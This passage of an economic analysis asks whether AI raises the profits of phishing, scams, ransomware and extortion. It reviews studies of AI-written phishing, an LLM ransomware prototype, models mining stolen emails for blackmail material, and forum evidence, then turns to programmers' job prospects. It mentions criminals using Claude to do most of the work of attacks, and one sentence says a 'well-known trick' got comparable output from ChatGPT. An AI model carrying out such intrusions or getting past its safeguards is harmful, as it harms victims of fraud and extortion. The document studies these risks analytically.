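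Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rates for AI and the experts could easily differ by 20 percentage points. Still, an earlier experiment, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), found a rate of 30% for AI-written emails and up to 66% for emails that followed an expert method. AI seems to have closed most of that gap within about a year, although the two experiments had different participants.

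Heiding and colleagues then estimated profit per hour, after subtracting what the offender could have earned in an ordinary job. For someone on Russian wages, fully automated phishing earned $95 an hour more than ordinary work, while expert phishing by hand earned $2 less. The experiment measured clicks, and nobody in it lost money, so the researchers estimated income by assuming that clicks lead to payments at the rate visitors to legitimate websites become customers. They used a low, a middle and a high value for that rate, which gave estimates for automated phishing from $18 to $339 an hour.

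The comparison with human experts also overstates AI's advantage. The experts sent a single email to everyone in their group of 25, but the profit estimate counts 30 minutes of labour for every recipient. If those 30 minutes covered all 25 people, expert phishing would earn about $81 an hour more than ordinary work, not far below AI's $95. The researchers expected such an email to work less well on larger and more varied groups, and they are probably right. If so, AI's advantage comes from writing a different message for each of thousands of dissimilar people, and it is small when one good message suits them all.

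Correcting AI's emails by hand reduced estimated profit from $95 to about $37 an hour, because the corrected emails did only slightly better and the extra time outweighed the gain. In this experiment, AI substituted for the skill of a persuasive writer. It complemented the skill of building the system, a job the researchers valued at 260 hours of an engineer's time, or $16,120. An offender would have to target 10,213 people to recover that sum at the middle conversion rate, and 54,123 at the low rate. A programmer who can build such a system has an advantage over a fraudster who cannot, but only while the system is hard to build. If building it took 26 hours instead of 260, the number of targets needed at the middle rate would fall to about 1,000, and many more offenders could afford to start.

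The hourly figures look less plausible over a year. At one message a minute for 2,000 hours, the offender would send 120,000 messages and collect about 1,500 payments of $136, or more than $200,000. That is over nine times the average Conti salary. The total leaves out the time needed to turn a click into a payment, which is why the researchers thought their estimates were probably too high. They also warned that the profits might last only until people and companies adapted.

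Some of that adaptation may come from AI as well. One of the models tested recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails without flagging any legitimate ones. If every mail provider could match that, an AI-written message would bring in less than the five cents it costs to send. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so it is weak evidence of how often such a filter would block real mail. Offenders would also try to write messages that the filter missed.

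### Whether AI makes scammers richer

Payment records measure scam revenue directly, so there is no need to convert clicks into money. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (Burns Koven, 2026) gave a US Senate committee such figures from Chainalysis, where she heads cyber threat intelligence. Cryptocurrency scams with visible payments to Chinese vendors of AI tools, such as software for faking a person's face or voice, took an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for other scams. They also received about 35 transfers a day instead of four.

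Chainalysis compared different operations, so the gap may arise because large operations are more likely to buy AI. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* instead describes it as the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them. That is plausible, since long-running investment and romance scams need trained people who can hold a conversation for weeks in the victim's language, and AI can supply much of that labour.

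Suppose AI has no effect, and every scam is either large, taking $3.5 million, or small, taking $500,000. If 90% of the scams that buy AI are large, compared with 7% of the others, the two groups average $3.2 million and $710,000, almost exactly the gap that Chainalysis found. Burns Koven's other figures suggest something like this is happening. By the same method, scams that buy ready-made phishing kits are 688 times more effective in dollar terms than ordinary scams, and those that buy social media accounts in bulk are 238 times more effective. Buying accounts can't by itself multiply a scam's income by 238, and the gap is that large because bigger operations buy more of everything.

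The comparison also has an error in the other direction, which would hide part of any real effect. Chainalysis can see only the AI tools that scammers buy with cryptocurrency, so its comparison group includes scams that use AI bought by other means. A better test would follow the same operations before and after their first purchase of AI tools, alongside similar operations that never bought any.

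Scams with AI links seem to earn more because they receive more payments rather than larger ones. Dividing each group's median daily revenue by its average number of transfers gives about $138 a transfer for these scams and $133 for the others, though this is crude because it mixes a median with an average. Even if AI caused all of the extra revenue, that money need not go to the people doing the work. Burns Koven notes that an estimated hundreds of thousands of people in scam compounds are victims of human trafficking. Tools that replace their labour would enrich whoever owns the operation.

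### Extortion with less labour

The lowest cost reported in this literature comes from a laboratory prototype. In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) had a language model carry out the later stages of an extortion attack, from choosing which files mattered to writing the demand. Each run used 23,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, and cost about $0.70 at OpenAI's GPT-5 prices. They argue that costs this low make it worth extorting smaller organisations that gangs used to ignore.

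Raz and colleagues' prototype starts with the attacker already inside the victim's computer and leaves out spreading through a network, evading security software, negotiating and collecting the money. In the earlier example, access cost $10,000. An affiliate earned about $18,000 from each of LockBit's smaller ransoms, so access at that price would take more than half of his share, and saving labour on the later stages would not change that. Small victims become attractive only if AI also makes access cheaper.

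An affiliate who used the prototype might also avoid the gang's commission, which pays partly for its software. Without the usual 20% commission, he would earn a quarter more from each ransom. But he might lose the use of the gang's name, which helps persuade victims that the threat is real.

AI could instead raise what each victim pays. Ordinary ransomware works because people want their files back, so those with good backups may not pay. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue that AI can search stolen material for what each victim would most want to keep private. In a test on the emails of 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, a model correctly worked out that one of them was having an affair. Searching the whole collection this way would cost several thousand dollars, so an extortionist would have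 needed to collect that much from that one discovery to break even.

That price will soon fall. On a simpler task, finding passwords in the same emails, a small model outperformed the original GPT-4 at less than a hundredth of the cost. A similar fall would cut the cost of searching for secrets to tens of dollars. Carlini and colleagues also spent $270 having a model look for flaws in 200 little-used browser extensions. It found three serious flaws, at $90 each plus the labour of checking 54 reports by hand. The researchers judged this too expensive for criminals at the time.

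Each of these experiments isolates one step of an attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate the effect on whole attacks. They asked nine cybersecurity experts to consider a hypothetical group of around ten people who extort small and medium-sized companies for roughly $100,000 a time. The experts estimated how AI of different abilities would change the number of attackers, how often they attacked, their chance of success and the damage, then discussed their reasons and estimated again. The researchers also put the questions to a language model simulating five experts with different professional backgrounds.

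The simulated experts agreed strongly that the size of a ransom depends on the victim's finances, backups and insurance, and that a more skilled attacker gets little more. They were five versions of one model, so their agreement is weak evidence. The human experts were divided. Some pointed out that gangs already set demands in proportion to a company's size, and that asking for more may only drive it out of business. Others thought AI could find more damaging material to threaten victims with, as Carlini and colleagues suggest. The human experts also expected AI to increase total harm far more than the simulated ones did, in some cases by more than ten times as much.

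If ransoms do depend on what victims can pay, AI can raise an affiliate's income mainly by adding victims. The models' results are consistent with this, showing more attackers and more successful attacks against small companies but little change for large ones. Some of the human experts doubted that gangs would want to attack much more often, since every attack risks attracting attention. They also said that the hardest barrier for a new affiliate is getting a gang to accept him, rather than anything technical. LockBit once asked for a deposit of one bitcoin, but its later $777 sign-up fee lowered that barrier without any help from AI.

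### How much the offender already knew

Attackers have used AI throughout whole attacks. CivAI's *AI is Changing the Economics of Cybercrime* describes two cases reported by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that criminals had used Claude for large-scale theft and extortion of personal data, and that one user had it look for sensitive information about a church's donors. Its investigators had seen a single person with AI finish in weeks what would normally take a team months. In November it reported an attack on about 30 organisations in which AI did 80–90% of the work. Anthropic attributed that attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group engaged in espionage, so it is evidence of how much labour AI can replace but not of how much criminals earn.

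If AI does 85% of the work and a person does the other 15%, that person can handle at most about seven times as many attacks. The gain will be smaller when the remaining 15% includes waiting for victims to reply or finding someone to launder the money.

CivAI does not say what the extortionist could have done without Claude. If he was already an experienced intruder, AI complemented his skill, and other experienced people might achieve as much with it. If he was a beginner, AI substituted for the skill, which could lower what others can charge for it. An AI company sees what a user asks for but may know little about his past, and it learns only of the cases it detects. Such cases can prove that one person can do a team's work, but they are a poor guide to how many people could do it or how much they earned.

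North Korean IT workers are harder to classify. North Korea's government places programmers in remote jobs with foreign companies under false identities and takes much of what they earn. Some use AI to get the jobs and do the work. The workers earn a salary for work an employer wanted, so AI raises their output by helping them do a legal job. The crime is using a false identity to get a job that would otherwise be closed to them.

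The yearly test hardly applies to workers directed by a government, but it would apply to someone who chose to do the same thing. Suppose the administrator, whose legal work is worth $24,000 a year, could use a false identity to hold a remote job paying $80,000. If she paid helpers $20,000, and her expected punishment and moral cost were the same as before, the scheme would be worth $42,000 to her. Most of the gain comes from the difference in wages between countries, and AI adds to it by helping her seem qualified or hold two jobs at once. But if AI does most of the job, her advantage would last only until the employer realised it could buy the AI instead of paying her salary.

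### Turning access into money

Herley argued that the bottleneck in many crimes is collecting the money. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a thief with stolen passwords needs money mules, people who accept the stolen money and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Each mule can be used only once or twice. One network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

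Suppose a fraudster spends 70% of his time obtaining access and 30% turning it into money. If AI made the first part ten times faster and left the second unchanged, each fraud would take 37% of the time it used to, so he could commit 2.7 times as many. If he also depended on a fixed supply of money mules, he could steal ten times as many passwords without earning more.

Cryptocurrency has loosened this limit because banks cannot reverse payments made in it. The offender still has to launder the proceeds, but he no longer needs a mule for every payment. AI should therefore raise the income of people who extort or defraud victims in cryptocurrency more than that of people who steal from bank accounts.

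## Who keeps the gain when everyone has the same tools

The first fraudster to use a new tool has an advantage over rivals who still work the old way. Once they all have it, they compete for the same victims faster, and he may earn no more than before. Rivals can compete away the extra money the tools bring in, victims can become harder to fool, and suppliers such as tool sellers and money launderers can raise their prices. The argument that AI tips skilled people towards crime assumes that offenders keep that extra money.

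### Phishing as an overfished sea

*A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) models phishing on the economics of fishing. Nobody owns the fish in the open sea, so every crew keeps fishing while its catch is worth more than its time, even when the boats together take more than the stock can replace. Economists call this the tragedy of the commons. In phishing, the stock is the money of people who still fall for the messages. It grows back at a limited rate, and each theft can shrink it by more than the sum stolen, because victims guard the rest more carefully. The amount that phishers can take year after year therefore rises with their combined effort up to a peak, then falls.

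Anyone can take up phishing, and people do so as long as an hour of it pays better than an hour of whatever else they could do. They stop joining when it no longer does, and by then the average phisher earns only what he could have earned elsewhere.

Suppose 50 people each spend 2,000 hours a year on phishing. Each attempt takes an hour, and each person could earn $20 an hour in an ordinary job. The average attempt brings in $30, minus $1 for every 10,000 attempts the group makes that year. Then AI makes each attempt faster.

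| Situation | People phishing | Attempts per year | Average take per attempt | Total stolen | Earnings per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has AI | 50 | 100,000 | $20.00 | $2.00 million | $20.00 |
| One person makes two attempts an hour | 50 | 102,000 | $19.80 | $2.02 million | $39.60 for him, $19.80 for the rest |
| Everyone makes two attempts an hour | 50 | 200,000 | $10.00 | $2.00 million | $20.00 |
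| Everyone makes four attempts an hour | About 31 | 250,000 | $5.00 | $1.25 million | $20.00 |

The first person to use AI nearly doubles his income. When the other 49 catch up, all 50 are back at $20 an hour. If AI doubles their speed again, only about 31 of them stay in fraud, and the rest go back to ordinary jobs. The public now receives two and a half times as many fraudulent messages as at the start, but loses less money to them. This is why Herley and Florêncio saw the growing volume of phishing email as a sign that phishers were doing badly.

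They also argued that easier phishing always lowers the total stolen, but the effect depends on the starting point. The first doubling in the table leaves the total unchanged, and a doubling from a lower starting point could raise it. Hourly income, which is what matters for a skilled person's choice, returns to $20 in every case.

That $20 is the legal wage of the people willing to join, who will be the worst-paid people able to do the job. Someone who could earn $40 an hour legally would have left long before. So a tool that lets less skilled people do the work ties a skilled offender's income to what those people could earn legally. As Herley put it in Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*, "low-skill jobs pay like low-skill jobs."

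Punishment and moral reluctance raise the income at which crime settles, but that income still depends on what the next recruit will accept. If that recruit could earn $20 an hour legitimately and needs an extra $10 to make up for risk and reluctance, income from crime settles at $30. Herley and Florêncio thought that the illegality of phishing would not affect earnings as long as there were enough willing recruits, but this is true only if those recruits demand nothing extra for the risk.

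Herley and Florêncio's evidence is weaker than their reasoning. They assumed that 0.37% of 165 million American web users typed a password into a fake site each year, that criminals got into half of those accounts, and that each victim lost $200, for a total of $61 million. Dividing that among the 113,000 participants that other researchers had counted in an underground market gives about $540 each. But one person can hold several accounts in such a market, many participants may never have phished anybody, and Herley and Florêncio warned that the total could be wrong by a factor of two or more. They also guessed that phishing losses were shrinking. GovAI's estimate that individuals now lose about $200 billion a year to cybercrime covers far more than phishing, but it suggests that offenders have found new sources of money.

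The model allows for temporary profits. English privateers raiding Spanish and French ships from 1625 earned more than the theory predicts, because the work was dangerous and few people knew how much bullion the ships carried. Those profits vanished within four years. The model also allows for losses, since people who gamble or believe stories of easy money may carry on even when they could earn more elsewhere.

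### What forum users say about their earnings

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked for these effects in an archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They searched for AI-related words and kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and 10 December 2025.

The researchers read about 3,200 of these threads closely. They chose 300 at random, spread another 300 across the topics their software identified, and used a language model to pick out 2,603 that seemed to be about coding with AI. The last group alone would have been misleading because it was full of programmers comparing tools, while the other threads showed more common and mundane uses, mostly in spam and fraud. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

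The benefits of AI went mainly to people who could already program. Experienced users saved time on routine code they would otherwise have looked up, and they knew enough to notice when the AI was wrong. Novices got less from AI than from ready-made scripts that circulate on the forums. Most success stories came from legal jobs and hobby projects. AI complemented programming skill, but that skill rarely limits a cybercriminal's income, because most cybercrime uses code that somebody else has already written.

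Hughes and colleagues found the clearest use of AI in spam websites, fake social media accounts and romance fraud, all of which offenders had already automated. Profit per unit was falling in these areas. People who fill websites with generated text to earn advertising money complained of declining revenue from 2024 onwards, and responded by producing more pages. Romance scammers complained that victims had become more suspicious and that some now preferred chatbots. Some scammers instead offered fewer, more personal conversations at a higher price.

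Other schemes often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week. At $300 a week, that is $15,600 a year, less than the average Conti salary. When forum users discussed copying one apparently successful AI-generated influencer, one bet that 4,995 out of 5,000 people who tried would fail.

Saturation in Herley and Florêncio's sense explains only part of this. Google's AI summaries reduced traffic to honest websites too, so spammers would have lost money even if no new rivals had appeared. The complaints also aren't backed by payment records.

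Hughes and colleagues later extended the sample to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads, and read 575 of them. From January 2026, many forum members took up Anthropic's Claude for coding, as legitimate programmers were doing. Newcomers still complained that they could not get usable results, but for programmers who could, AI had become necessary to keep up. People announced that they had finished software with AI, then complained that they could not make money from it. Prices for software services were dropping, and some users supplemented their fraud income with low-paid manual work. This resembles the third row of the table, where everybody works faster without earning more.

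Open forums are a poor place to look for the most successful offenders, because invitation-only groups aren't visible there and many conversations have moved to messaging apps. The researchers recognized this but argued that if AI were making people rich, sellers would be advertising tools and guides, as they did with earlier methods. They found very little such advertising. This is a good argument for methods that stay profitable after others learn them, but a weaker one for methods that saturate quickly, because the one person in the table earning $39.60 an hour would earn less if others copied the method.

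### Selling to other criminals

Skilled offenders who earn their money by writing software for other criminals face a more direct threat. In June 2026 the security company Sophos published *AI in the underground*, a study of underground forums where some users feared that AI would leave less work for people who write malware and scripts by hand. One user also complained that the products would get worse as developers handed their coding to AI (Palmer 2026, *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too*).

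Despite the fear of losing work, the dark web job adverts that Kaspersky collected show no fall in developers' pay, but they stop in June 2025, before the mass adoption that Hughes and colleagues saw. Attitudes have certainly shifted since Sophos first studied the forums in November 2023 and returned a year later. It found mostly scepticism both times, as *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* recounts.

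Since January 2026, Sophos has seen more criminals offering to hire or team up with people skilled at using AI, including prompt engineers, who specialise in writing instructions for AI models. Malware authors who only write code now compete with tools that other criminals can subscribe to, but those who can also use AI well may keep their income.

Tool sellers may profit even when their buyers do not. Herley and Florêncio suggested that experienced phishers who had found the work unprofitable would sell services to newcomers who had yet to learn this. Renting out a spam network can earn more than using it if renters believe the stories about easy money. Sellers now market AI in the same way. Sophos found adverts for chatbots supposedly designed for fraud and malware, but did not test whether they worked, and some sellers seemed to be adding an AI label to established products. Hughes and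 colleagues noticed a rise in scams selling fake access to Claude. Such purchases raise the buyer's k without raising g.

But sellers face competition too. The makers of one early criminal chatbot withdrew it, saying that anybody could get the same results from ChatGPT with a well-known trick. Sellers keep the gain only if they have something others cannot copy, such as a long reputation or a steady supply of stolen passwords.

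### Extortionists with too many victims

Evidence that some offenders do gain from AI emerged in late 2026. *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports a Reuters survey of 16 companies that respond to cyberattacks, insure against them or sell technology. Most reported steep increases in breaches in October, many of 30% to 100%. Sygnia, an Israeli company that helps victims recover, said attacks had tripled from a year earlier, and in one day it turned away as many victims as it had from January to June. Experts attributed much of the surge to AI agents, which can carry out long, complex operations with little supervision.

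The companies did not all agree. Rapid7 counted 41% more incidents than a year earlier but no increase in severe ones, and Sophos and Huntress saw no increase at all. Most of these companies also sell protection against the attacks they described. Incident counts also don't show how much attackers earned. If attacks and attackers both increased by 60% in October, the average attacker was no better off. Rapid7's figures suggest that many of the additional attacks were minor, the kind newcomers would tend to start with.

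One anecdote suggests that the gains are real. Sygnia's chief executive, Guy Segal, told Reuters that an American company had agreed to pay a ransomware gang, and the gang replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently." This is a single message, passed on by the head of a company that profits from alarm about hacking. But a gang would have little reason to invent the delay, since a victim who waits may find another way to recover and decide not to pay. If the message was sincere, the gang had more victims than its staff could handle, and competition from other gangs had not left it short of them.

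Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl had already argued in *Beyond the Hype*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that ransomware gangs have an effectively unlimited supply of victims because so many organisations are poorly protected. When the Cl0p gang used a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit to steal data relating to more than a thousand victims at once, it apparently struggled to manage them all.

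On the other hand, Sophos' *Laughter in the dark* describes three gangs encrypting the same organisation's files, one after another, in a crowded market where gangs compete for targets. Both accounts can be right. Criminals who sell access to hacked networks may sell the same access to several gangs, so gangs can attack the same target even where weak targets are plentiful.

A gang can gain from breaking into more companies than it can negotiate with if it can tell which victims would pay the most. Suppose its negotiators can handle 20 victims a month, and a third of victims would pay $200,000 and the rest $50,000. If the gang breaks into 20 companies a month, it expects to collect about $2 million. If AI raises that to 60, the gang can pursue the 20 that would pay $200,000 and collect $4 million from the same number of ransoms.

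### Whether collection is the new bottleneck

A gang like the one in Segal's story is short of staff to deal with victims. AI may soon ease that shortage, because much of the work is reading documents and exchanging messages. Lyne and MacColl expect AI to matter most at this stage. They cite a group called FulcrumSec, which used a language model to search stolen data for material to pressure a victim during negotiations. They also cite Leak Bazaar, an online market that opened in March 2026 to sell data from ransomware attacks. Its operators say machine learning separates the valuable documents from the junk, though Sophos has not confirmed this. If such markets last, gangs will earn some income even from victims who refuse to pay.

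Criminals seem to have found much less use for AI in turning the proceeds into usable money. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from February 2018 to January 2026 in nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a large dark web forum. They sorted the communities into six stages of a fraud, from technical tools to laundering, and searched for 32 AI-related expressions.

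| Stage of the fraud | Posts and comments mentioning AI | Share of that stage's content |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools | 682 | 1.04% |
| Obtaining card data | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fraud techniques | 286 | 0.17% |
| Forged identities | 30 | 0.18% |
| Attacks on bank accounts | 3 | 0.05% |
| Laundering | 5 | 0.04% |

AI first came up in discussions of laundering in February 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release. Posts about laundering also drew more replies than posts about any other stage, which Sundriyal and colleagues interpret as a sign that the work is complicated and people need help. This fits Herley's view that cashing out is the hard part of fraud, and suggests that AI has so far sped up the earlier stages.

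Mentions are an imperfect measure of use, however. Launderers have more reason than most to be discreet, three and five mentions are very few, and the data stop nine months before the October surge. Hughes and colleagues offer some support, as they studied a different set of forums and found no market for AI services that automate cashing out.

If collection is the bottleneck, the people who control it can claim much of the gain. Suppose an affiliate collects two ransoms a year, each leaving him $50,000 before laundering, and pays a 10% fee. He keeps $90,000 and the launderer gets $10,000. With AI, he and his rivals each collect four, and launderers respond by raising their fee to 40%. He now keeps $120,000 and the launderer gets $80,000. The affiliate's output has doubled, but his income has risen by only a third, while the launderer's has risen eightfold. Rising laundering fees would be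 direct evidence of this, but none of these studies tracks them.

### Profit in fewer hands

AI could also concentrate criminal profit by helping large gangs do without outside partners. An attack that depends on four independent partners, each of whom does their job properly 90% of the time, succeeds about 66% of the time. If AI lets the gang do two of those jobs itself without fail, the rate rises to 81%. A gang that does everything itself can offer a more reliable service, attract more customers, including smaller groups, and spend what they pay on improving it.

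Saturation has the same effect. When each fake account or spam page earns very little, only people who run thousands of them make a living. Hughes and colleagues found that managing automation on that scale takes skill, though not necessarily in programming. They also saw more talk in 2026 of using large banks of mobile phones to get past technology companies' checks, which takes money a beginner may not have.

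AI that lets a gang do without partners may also let those partners work on their own. In the extreme case, which Hughes and colleagues call the "Stand-Alone Complex", one person runs what used to be a whole gang's operation. They saw only faint signs of this.

So far there is little sign that large gangs are taking over. Lyne and MacColl note that many cybercrime groups have split up in the past couple of years. On the Dread forum, 72% of users posted about only one stage of fraud, and just 89 of 50,761 accounts were active in all three of the later stages and at least one of the earlier ones. Those 89 wrote nearly 7% of everything in the sample, but that doesn't show that they earned more.

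Very large thefts can concentrate profit without any change in how gangs are organised. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. That would pay more than 270,000 people the average Conti salary for a year.

A skilled person who joins a dominant gang would share in its profits only if he had some bargaining power, which Conti's salaried reverse engineers evidently lacked.

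## What AI does to legal pay for the same skills

A reverse engineer can leave a gang that underpays him if a legal employer will hire him. The value of that option, w in the yearly test, depends on his chance of getting the job as well as on the salary, but official pay statistics cover only the salary. The median software developer in the United States earned $135,980 in May 2025, according to a copy of government figures on officeblues. That is about twice the average US wage of $69,770 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

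Pay statistics leave out people who want a skilled job and can't get one, so average pay can rise while the job market gets worse. Suppose a company employs five senior programmers at $150,000 and five juniors at $90,000, an average of $120,000. If two juniors leave and the company doesn't replace them, the average rises to $127,500, even though a graduate's prospects there have worsened.

Longer job searches also reduce w, even if salaries stay the same. The median laid-off technology worker took 3.2 months to find a new job in 2024 and 4.7 months in 2026, according to *Is California a preview of what AI does* in the human-resources magazine HCAMag. If those figures are right, a programmer on a $120,000 salary who loses her job once in the year and searches for the median time would earn $73,000 in 2026, 17% less than the $88,000 she would have earned in 2024.

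A beginner who can't find work loses experience as well as pay. Suppose a programmer's pay starts at $80,000 and rises by $10,000 with each year of experience. She earns $500,000 over five years if she starts work immediately, but only $380,000 if she spends the first year without a job. The delay costs her $120,000 because she loses the first year's $80,000 and then earns $10,000 less in each of the next four years.

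### The payroll study of young workers

The most detailed evidence on who gets hired comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records on 3.5 to 5 million full-time US workers a month. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026 so that firms joining or leaving ADP could not distort the totals. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Software development is in the most exposed group.

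| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed groups | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed groups | +10% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed groups | About +10% |
| All workers | About +6% |

For every 100 jobs young workers held in AI-exposed occupations in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, there are now 89. If these jobs had grown as fast as young workers' jobs in other occupations, there would be 110, so the shortfall is 19%. The same calculation with data up to July 2025 gave 15%, so the gap is still widening.

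Firms created this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by laying off more of them. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell in both more and less exposed occupations. Base pay hardly differed between the two kinds of occupation, but ADP's figures omit bonuses and shares, so a cut in those could go unnoticed. For a young programmer, then, w has fallen mainly because jobs are harder to get.

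Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of whether people asked Claude to do a task or to help with it. Among 22–25-year-olds, employment did markedly worse in occupations where Claude did the work, and no worse where it helped. Among workers over 40, employment did slightly better where it helped. This may be because AI replaces textbook knowledge, which is most of what graduates have, and complements the knowledge people gain from years on the job.

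### Interest rates, over-hiring and degrees

Fortune (2026) reports that critics, including economists at Google, objected as soon as the first version of the study appeared in August 2025. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Sabet and colleagues, 2026) dates the decline to early 2022. The US Federal Reserve began its steepest rise in interest rates for four decades that March, and adverts for software developers peaked at about the same time, after heavy hiring during the pandemic. Frank and colleagues also cite researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who found that adverts for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations fell at similar rates. If AI were replacing beginners first, junior adverts should have fallen faster.

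Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the interest-rate explanation by comparing occupations that are equally sensitive to rates. Young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI still fell 17.8 percentage points behind the least exposed, compared with 17.9 points without this adjustment. The occupations hurt most by rising rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. But the study's measure of rate sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly captures industries that make goods, so it may understate how much higher rates hurt software companies.

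Over-hiring explains the early part of the decline better than the later part. Young workers in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed between 2018–19 and the middle of 2020, and had lost those gains by November 2022. A correction for over-hiring would have stopped there, but they lost about 17 more points, including while interest rates were falling. The result also holds when the researchers leave out computer occupations or technology firms.

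Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap halved to about 9 points. After they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The smaller figure is the better estimate if graduates are doing badly for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. But if AI replaces what universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

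The payroll sample also overstates the national gap. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in ADP's records but only 2 points in a large government survey. But in professional, information and financial services, the gap was 23 points in ADP's records and 21 in the survey. Many programmers and security staff work in those industries, so the payroll figures are probably more reliable for them than for the whole economy.

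Firms' own explanations do not establish whether AI or a weak economy is to blame for cuts in entry-level hiring. In a survey described in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), 41.9% of firms with persistently falling revenue expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5% of firms whose revenue was neither steadily falling nor steadily rising. Firms in trouble may be blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway, but they may also have the most reason to buy AI instead of hiring. A weak economy and AI can reinforce each other, and a beginner who can't find work loses the same income whichever is the cause.

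### Studies that find less

In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026), two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, counted workers of all ages in occupations that require a lot of programming, including software developers, web developers and system administrators. The number of these workers had been growing by 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and has grown by about 1% a year since.

Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would be if every industry had kept them at a constant share of its workforce. This benchmark separates problems specific to coders from problems in their industries, since a rise in interest rates that shrinks a whole industry would lower the benchmark too. The actual number of coders grew about 3 percentage points a year more slowly, which amounts to roughly 9% fewer coding jobs after three years. A correction after companies over-hired coders would produce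 the same gap, but growth also remained slow when the researchers left out 2022 and 2023, when a correction should have been strongest. System administrators make up only about 4% of the group, so the results are weak evidence about them.

Layoff data show a milder effect. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) found no statewide surge in claims from AI-exposed occupations up to May 2026. Claims did rise among graduates in those occupations, in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology industries. But only people who have already held a job can claim, so these figures leave out graduates who have never been hired. Those graduates are also worse off than laid-off workers, who can draw up to $450 a week for 26 weeks, or $11,700, which sets a minimum for their w.

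Household surveys include graduates who have never had a job. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers or with older graduates. The result held when they added people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job.

This is less of a contradiction than it seems. In ADP's records, total employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by only 2%, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the jobs lost. Many young people who would have become programmers seem to be doing other work, and a household survey counts them as employed even if that work pays less or offers little chance of advancement.

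Suppose the administrator is 24 and her chance of a $30,000 job falls by 19%, from 80% to about 65%. If the alternative is no work, w falls from $24,000 to $19,500. If she can get a $15,000 job in the 15% of cases where she loses the better one, w falls to $21,750, a drop of 9%. Crime was worth $22,000 to her, so even the smaller drop makes it worth slightly more than legal work. If the fallback job paid $20,000, w would be $22,500 and legal work would still be worth more.

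Broader studies disagree with each other. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) contrasts Johnston and Makridis, who found that exposure to AI went with higher employment in US industries up to 2024, with Tucker, who found less hiring of young people in exposed industries right after ChatGPT's release. Some of the trends Tucker found may have begun before the release. Hyman and colleagues cite Danish records in which firms that adopted AI did not change their employment significantly. But *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes research by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that junior jobs declined relative to senior ones at firms that adopted AI, mainly because those firms hired fewer juniors. AI can evidently have a large effect on who gets hired without changing total employment much.

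### Why output doubled and pay did not

AI also makes programmers in legitimate jobs much more productive. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026 in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, comparing each developer's output before and after they began using AI.

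Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using the tools and kept rising with experience. The company approached its target after ten months. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. Pull requests also became larger, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. The gain was similar for junior and senior staff. But the company paid for unlimited AI use, so He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound for the industry.

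Because of the extra code, each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. By the end, software did most of the checking. Human attention had become scarce, but quality did not obviously suffer, since the share of changes that engineers later had to undo stayed flat.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found the same bottleneck among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The gains from AI shrank at every step towards a finished product.

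| Measure of output | Level after adopting all AI tools (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
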